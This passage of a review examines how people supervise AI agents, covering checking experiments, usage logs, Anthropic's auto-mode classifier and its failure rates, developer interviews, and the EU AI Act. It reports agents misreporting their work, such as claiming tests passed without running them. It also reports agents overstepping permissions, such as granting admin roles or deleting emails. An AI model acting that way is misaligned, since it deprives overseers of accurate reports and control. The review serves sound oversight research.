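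Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help a returning user understand what has happened, rotation of supervisors, and ways to maintain people's skills at the task itself. Some of these would require more effort from people, and He and colleagues' participants already found involvement tiring. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers train later models on the responses of inattentive supervisors. A careless approval would then also teach the model that the action was acceptable.

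## Experiments on checking finished work

A person who checks finished work can take their time, reread any step and open the websites the agent used. Errors should therefore be easier to catch than during a run, although it may be too late to undo them. In the experiments, people still missed roughly a third to three fifths of the wrong results, depending on the study and the display.

### A calculation with hidden assumptions

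Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-using agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer, compared with one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe searches.

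The calculation itself is simple. If a is the price of an adult ticket, y and t are the prices for the older and younger child, and m is the cost of the passes, the family saves

4 × (2a + y + t) − m

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for the older child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. An estimate that is $5 too high adds $20 to the saving, and someone who checks only the arithmetic won't catch the error.

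The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although there are separate prices for residents. If the adult price is off by $5, the answer changes by $40. Only two participants noticed the assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. That museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, so the agent's assumption about where the family lived seems to have depended on the website's layout.

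The count of ten wrong answers is lenient, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. Some choices had no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average, highest or weekend price.

### Three summaries of the same kind of work

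In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a shorter summary would help people judge a finished answer. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short text whose underlined phrases opened the matching screenshots (the "citation" display);
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

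Participants could always open the full trace as well. The paper reports percentages, from which the counts below follow.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

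The checklist did best, but people took about a third longer with it than with the other displays. Its results on wrong answers differed from the flowchart's by only six judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to spot. Scoring differed too, because "insufficient information" counted as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation display but to only one of the two in each of the others. The study could identify a promising design, but its percentages can't establish which display is best.

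### A faster check that caught no more errors

The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they used an ordinary trace, and for the other four a new display that added requirements and assumptions to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers balanced which display came first and which tasks went with each.

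| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when a participant recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The times differed by 41 seconds and typically varied by about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the typical variation gives a Hedges' g of 0.67, which a correction for small samples lowers to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels don't measure practical importance, and a user may not care about 41 seconds.

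With 12 participants, the confidence intervals are very wide. The display could save a lot of time or cause a slight delay. Its effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show that the display makes no difference. The interval for the increase in participants' confidence only just excludes zero. That increase is also less certain than the interval suggests, because the comparison includes only the errors people missed, several of which may have come from the same person.

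The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new display. Accuracy rose only because participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. Even if they had recognised 18 of the 24 wrong answers with the new display, chance could still have explained the difference.

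Faster checks still save money, but the saving here was small. The average time over all answers, right and wrong, fell from 233 to 221 seconds, which is worth about $0.10 at $30 an hour. If an agent is right 98% of the time and rejecting a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer now has to cost about $170 for such a check to pay for itself, down from about $179.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested a display that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms. Fourteen people reviewed eight answers from web agents, four of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer themselves. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with a list of source links. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it. Their average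 confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

Neither study tested whether the extra confidence leads to worse decisions. Both probably overstate how many errors people would catch in everyday use. Many participants redid the agent's work in a browser, and several in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wouldn't make that effort for low-stakes tasks. A user who has to repeat the task to check it also loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

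### Why more checking may reveal nothing

*Looks Fine to Me* recorded what people did while they checked. Thirty-six participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Before handing in each solution, they had to run automatic checks, and the researchers told them that these covered only basic functionality. The agent's code came in three conditions, each of which every participant met twice:

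- **Correct code** passed the checks.
- **A silent defect** broke a less obvious requirement, but the code still passed.
- **A visible failure** made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

People readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there are results, or 39%. The rate ranged from one of 12 for code that merged back-to-back classes to nine of 12 for code that added up a member's bill. People's confidence on these tasks averaged 4.13 out of 5 and hardly varied from task to task, so it gave little indication of which defects they would miss.

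The billing code shows why many checks revealed nothing. It was supposed to subtract refunds, but it ignored them, just as it correctly ignored cancelled charges. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

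Only the third test exposes the defect. The first two reveal nothing about refunds, however often someone runs them. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, has the same weakness.

Let p be the chance that the work is right before a test, and m the chance that wrong work would pass it. If right work always passes, the chance that work which passed is right is

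p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

In the experiment, half the solutions that initially passed the automatic checks had a silent defect, so p was 50%. A test that every defective solution passes (m = 1) leaves the chance that a passing solution is correct at 50%. A test that only one in ten defective solutions would pass raises that chance to 91%. Repeating the weaker test doesn't help, because the same defective code will pass again.

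The researchers followed each task through the stages of a successful check:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| The checking concerned a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop came between the first two stages, so most participants checked something, but their checks often couldn't reveal the defect. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

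After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round more of their checks were relevant and they understood the evidence better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Typing speed and cursor movement didn't indicate whether people had fixed a defect or missed it. People spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

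More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The 39% average applies only to the defects the researchers planted, and at least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

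### What leads people to accept a wrong result

**A reasonable process can produce a wrong result.** In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often justified it by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". In the aquarium task, it is sensible to find the prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes, but the answer can still be wrong if the agent guessed one of the prices.

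Looking at the process can still help. One participant spotted an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether hikers who recommended a trail had children. A process summary can reveal a missing step, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent carried out each step properly. Participants also found it hard to interpret a result without knowing how the agent had reached it, so removing the process from the display wouldn't solve the problem.

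**The agent's choice of evidence influences what people check.** A participant in the same study complained that an agent's citations make people follow the agent's path, although the web has many other sources. In the third study, participants often checked the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The green ticks may have added to their confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement had a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

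Final reports leave out even more. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. On average, the agent's final report mentioned about one action in 11. The median session had 59 actions, so any readable report has to leave out most of them. But some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent stated that all tests had passed, when it had searched through the test files but never run them.

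The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan, the log and the report by sorting actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing. This method can't show which statements were false, or why the reports were closer to the plan in those cases. But it suggests that someone who approved a plan and later compares the report with it may find that the two match even though the agent did something else.

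**People's standards change when they see the result.** In the recipe search, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna appetizers but decided that five were "probably good enough". Others added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format. These changes are often sensible, because people learn what they want by seeing what is available. But users may also lower their standards to fit whatever the agent delivered, and an observer can't easily tell the difference. Experiments that score every answer as right or wrong can't capture these changes in standards.

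### Which changes to the display might help

The practical case is clearest for stating assumptions. A user who reads "assumes you don't live in Washington" can quickly correct it if it's wrong, while someone who sees only the final saving has no reason to think about residency. Participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the third study, several participants expected the list to be more useful in daily life than in the experiment, where the tasks had fixed answers and didn't depend on their own circumstances.

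But the third study found no increase in detection, and one participant accepted a result partly because its assumptions made sense. The researchers also wrote the lists of assumptions by hand. A real agent would have to identify its own assumptions, and it may leave out a guess that it has treated as a fact.

A display should also show what the agent looked for and didn't find. If it had shown in the aquarium task that the older child's price was missing, the user would have known that any figure for it was a guess. The same applies when an agent reports that nothing exists. In the second study, the agent answered that no gym near a New York park offered classes before 7 a.m., but three did. "I found none on these two sites" is a much weaker claim than "there are none", and it helps the user decide where else to look.

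One participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other summaries seemed overconfident. HANSEL can also reveal missing evidence. When an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from general knowledge, there was no page to show as evidence, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an empty list would alert the user. Neither study tested this feature separately, so its effect on detection is unknown. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the relevant pages in a technical test, so a missing page doesn't always mean the agent had no evidence.

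The results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest a third change, which is to point the user to a test that the work could fail. For example, a display could show that the automatic checks never included a refund and suggest trying one. The study didn't include such a display, but related evidence comes from programming. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who used a tool that proposed tests were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly. However, some of the proposed tests were wrong, and when a user misjudged a test, the tool could discard every correct version of the program.

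People may find the tests as hard to judge as the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to assess assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. Participants were more confident with a poor explanation than with none, and less accurate than with a good one.

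A concrete example is probably easier to judge than a general rule written in code. Most people can tell that a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund should leave nothing to pay. Computer-using agents could offer similar tests on the screen. To check the pizza order, the user could open the cart and count the items instead of reading the log. For the aquarium, they could tick the residency box and see whether the price changes.

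## How people supervise agents in daily use

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to test an agent's work and how closely to watch it. Companies that run agents record what users do, such as how often they approve, refuse or interrupt. These records can't show how many errors people catch, because nobody knows which actions were wrong. Most of the records come from coding agents. Interviews and staged studies help explain why people act as they do, and some of those studies involve agents that operate a screen.

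### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but only single tool calls from the public API, through which other companies build their own agents on Claude. A tool call is one request by the model to use a tool, for example to run a command or send a message. Anthropic can't reliably link the API calls into runs.

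Some measures, such as how long Claude Code works before it stops, come directly from the logs. Claude made the classifications that required judgement, such as whether a person was involved, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data.

Claude Code users changed two habits as they gained experience. A "turn" here is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

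| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | about 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action and can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

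That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who still use a product after 750 sessions probably liked it from the start. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, so part of the first trend is people finding the setting that turns approvals off. The two trends are separate averages, which don't show whether the interruptions happened in the sessions without approvals.

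Even if Anthropic is right, experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The logs don't show whether those users were watching and satisfied or had stepped away.

Many interruptions seem to have had purposes other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can notice that an agent is stuck without following what it does. In other cases, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements.

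Most turns are also too short to need much watching, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, so long unattended work was growing but still rare.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%).

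Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. This warning is important because complex tasks contain more decisions, so even an agent that chose at random when to ask would ask more often on them. To show that the questions are well placed, someone would have to compare the decisions where the agent asked with those where it guessed, and check which guesses were wrong.

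Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. The agent may have needed less help, but the employees may also have learned to write better instructions.

### How often a person is involved

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgments for a random sample of 998,481 calls, using the instructions and conversation around each one.

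Anthropic's researchers checked some of the classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. This can happen when the agent is only sorting or analysing a person's message. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper limit. However, a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

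Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones. A person can hardly approve every step when a task has hundreds of them.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of runs. If a run takes 50 actions, it contains 0.4 irreversible ones on average, so up to two in five runs could include one, depending on how much these actions cluster. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where long series of file edits add many reversible actions to the count. An agent that books travel and answers email probably takes a higher share of irreversible actions.

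In the largest study of a browser agent, researchers from Harvard and Perplexity analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose agent acts on websites for the user. They examined who uses such agents, how much and for what. According to the summary in *AI Agent Adoption Study*, productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent, and over time users moved from media and travel towards more demanding topics. The study didn't cover how often users check or stop the agent, and nobody seems to have published data on this for agents that work through a screen.

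One of the researchers, writing as jeremyzyang in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes a later study of Perplexity's products. In this account, agents shift people's work from running tasks step by step toward setting goals and checking results. If so, checking becomes a larger part of the job even though each run involves fewer approvals.

### Approving almost everything

According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The 97% excludes the many requests that never reached a person. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that permits anything run through Python permits nearly everything, because a Python program can issue almost any command.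 Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

In practice, some users read each manual approval request, others approve out of habit, and a sizeable group never sees one. Manual approval is therefore less careful than its designers may have intended, and any replacement has to be compared with this mix of behavior.

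### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, its automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an action passes through it:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.
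2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since software that stores earlier versions lets the user inspect them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions for judging actions. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, a second pass looks at the same material, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision.

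The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removed the results that tools return, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

Auto mode mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and usefulness for the task isn't enough. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole group of them from the shared server. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

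Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more of the actions that should have been stopped. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases include only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed might also be harder for the classifier to catch.

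In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. People make the same kind of mistake, and a confirmation request that named the consequence would establish whether the user agrees.

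### When control returns to the person

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user doesn't have to deal with every block, and a needless one usually leads to a single retry by the agent, which is much less disruptive than an interruption. In the train-ticket calculation, this makes F, the loss from each wrong rejection, very small, so auto mode can tolerate some of them.

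After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. If it is running without anyone to ask, it stops. There are some actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending confidential code outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

This hand-over depends on counting blocks, so it works when the reviewer judges an action doubtful. If the reviewer wrongly concludes that the user agreed to something, there is no block to count. The reviewer's confident mistakes therefore go through without the person being told, as happened with the clinical audits that systems accepted without review.

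Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. To justify the change, it cited people's habit of approving nearly everything, the experiment in which 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did, and records from real sessions.

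There were also commercial reasons. Fewer prompts let the agent work longer by itself. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those customers may already have been more productive.

Willison agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in that experiment. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineers write that for someone who reads every request carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

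### Harm in real sessions

Records from real sessions provide the closest comparison of the two arrangements in daily use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting records from a live database.

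Serious harm (severity 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic reports that a gap between the two remained at every severity level it tested.

The comparison has a serious weakness because its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the auto mode sessions. The percentages would then give about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the system flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number of sessions behind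 the percentages.

Users also chose their mode, perhaps according to the task. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval on because mistakes there can do more damage, which would give the manual group more opportunities for serious harm. Session length could have the opposite effect, since auto mode allows longer sessions with more chances for something to go wrong.

The grading is another reason for doubt. The grading model had to decide whether a user had asked for an action, and auto mode's classifier makes most of its mistakes on that same question. If the two models make the same mistakes, the grader may overlook harm that the classifier let through. Anthropic does not report checking these grades against human judgments.

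It is also unclear what "manual approval" meant in these sessions. A user with broad standing approval rules may never have seen the harmful command, so part of auto mode's advantage could come from suspending those rules. The figures are some evidence that auto mode is no worse than what people were actually doing, but they are little help in judging how it compares with a person who reads each request.

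### What developers say they do

Interviews show how much supervision takes place where approval records don't capture it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about their work with coding agents. They sorted what the developers described into four kinds of supervision:

| Kind of work | Typical examples | What makes it difficult |
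|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Writing standing instructions, listing what the agent must never delete | Developers know little about how the agent works, and it doesn't always obey |
| Planning together | Drafting a plan with the agent, splitting a task into small parts | It is hard to tell how much detail the agent needs |
| Monitoring in real time | Reading the log, pausing or stopping the agent | The agent's stated reasons may not match its actions |
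| Review afterwards | Reading the changed code, running tests | The code is unfamiliar, and each correction calls for another review |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had already divided the work into small pieces, which an agent finished quickly. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave everything to the agent, because it made a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

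When users did notice trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. Run length also predicted failure well in *CURA*'s tests of a desktop agent. But correcting the agent midway often didn't work. One developer described stopping the agent, rewriting the instructions and starting again because redirecting it didn't help.

How much the developers reviewed depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

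For reviewing finished work, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts. Each saves a lot of time, and earlier experiments and records suggest where most of them fail:

- **Treating the plan as an account of the work.** Some developers checked the plan and paid little attention to what happened in between. But in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the final report resembled the plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the change.
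- **Treating passed tests as proof.** One developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests. This works only if the tests cover the right cases. The billing code that ignored refunds passed every test without a refund in it.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced at summaries, the names of functions or diagrams they had asked the agent to draw. A missing part may stand out this way, but a wrong number usually doesn't.
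- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

The last shortcut is the most worrying because people check least where they are least able to notice an error. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their results matched. Comparing results helps if the agents make different mistakes, but not if both rely on the same outdated page.

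Dhanorkar and colleagues think people who take these shortcuts are settling for good-enough supervision because full supervision would take too long, not because they are lazy. The calculation of when a check is worth the effort supports this up to a point. A shortcut is reasonable if it catches the serious errors, but the developers had no way of knowing which errors theirs missed.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. People with less experience probably find supervision harder. The interviews also took place before the longer agent runs of 2026. Giving agents small tasks and glancing at their work may no longer be enough to supervise runs of that length.

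The more recent interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* had similar findings. How closely people supervised depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several participants skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### What users ask for on the screen

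In the study by Cheng and colleagues, from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, 20 people used the simulated browser agent to book holiday homes or shop. The researchers planned problems in the tasks. In one, the agent got stuck in a loop because the requested option didn't exist. In others, it chose the wrong option without any sign of a problem, made a purchase, or contacted someone.

Participants wanted to be able to see everything the agent did, but most said they wouldn't watch it all in real life, because the agent would then save them little time. One said a stop button is "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't looking at the screen. Participants wanted the agent to report problems and tell them when it changed an agreed plan. Reporting problems is demanding because the agent has to recognise them first.

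They consistently wanted the agent to ask permission before doing anything irreversible, and some wanted to hear from it only then. One would have let it log in, fill in the payment details and do everything else up to the final click. Another expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza without asking once they had come to trust it, but to be more careful with larger sums.

Unfamiliarity, as well as risk, could make participants want the agent to check with them. One participant wanted to go step by step when registering a bus card because they had never done it before, though little was at stake. A rule based only on the size of the possible loss would not cover such cases.

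In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used a real agent for five everyday tasks. The agent was OpenClaw, the same one that deleted Summer Yue's emails. OpenClaw worked mostly through files and commands, with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
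|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without asking, although many thought the message was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret an action they hadn't authorised even when the agent did it well.

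The name doesn't fit every case. The task was to write and send the email, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused first. The student had agreed to an email without yet knowing what it would say. Plan review lets a user approve the task at the start, but not the finished message, which is a separate decision.

The researchers designed the assignment check to be the highest-stakes of the five tasks. Yet the students trusted the agent about as much on it as on the low-stakes tasks, and they wanted to be asked less than on any other task. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to be asked. But in the assignment check, the agent only gave advice, and the student still had to submit the file. The email couldn't be taken back and another person would see it, and the agent also did worst on that task. With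 only one email task, it's impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

Smaller surprises bothered people too. Eight students mentioned that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. They needed only a notice, not a confirmation request.

### Trust, control and what people report

People who trust an AI may still check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 engineering students each answered seven questions about short videos and then saw an AI's answers. After each AI answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4. They also said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or leave the task to it entirely.

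The students' trust was high (3 or 4) in 217 of the 392 trials, but in 172 of these (79.3%) they still chose to check the answer or do without the AI. At the highest rating, they would have handed over the task completely in only 27 of 64 trials. They became more willing to delegate from one question to the next, although their trust didn't rise over the session. Growing familiarity or tiredness may explain this.

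These students only had to say that they would check, which took no effort. The AI answered questions and took no actions. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, and propose recording what people actually hand over to an AI, what they inspect afterwards and whether they take back control when something goes wrong.

The same limit applies to the interviews and to the other staged studies. A student who rates the wish to approve actions at 4.65 may still click "approve" without reading by the fiftieth email. A developer who reports reading every line can't report the errors they missed. People may also overstate how careful they are, or not notice how their habits have changed. Self-reports are good evidence of what people find frightening or tiresome, and of reasons that logs don't record, but they can't show what share of errors people catch.

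### Whether rules should require approval

These findings bear on a dispute over whether governments should require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic argues against such a rule, saying it would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer, since experienced users move from approving to monitoring anyway. It thinks rules should require that people be in a position to notice problems and step in, without prescribing how.

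The evidence against requiring people to approve every action is fairly strong. People approve nearly all requests, they turn prompts off when there are too many, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. The evidence for monitoring agents and interrupting them when needed is weaker. A higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that users interrupt in time, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed hardly monitored their agents at all. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this approach, because it sells an agent that is more valuable when it works for longer without a person.

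One argument for guaranteed human control is that it works even when nobody is watching. If a rule requires approval before an agent sends money, the agent can't send it without that approval, even if it misreads the user's wishes or the user is in another room. Monitoring can't guarantee this. Approval also makes it clear who made the decision, which matters even if the user would have agreed anyway. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, Mitchell and colleagues went further and argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with their autonomy.

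This argument is strongest for a small number of serious actions. It doesn't justify requiring a person to approve every file search, which would probably weaken the guarantee because people would stop reading the requests. Anthropic's objection to approving everything also doesn't apply to a compulsory pause before a large payment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides which actions need a person's approval, and whether a company may leave that decision to a model.

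Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require approval of each action. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, for example in hiring or credit decisions, so an agent that buys museum tickets would normally fall outside it. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

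- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

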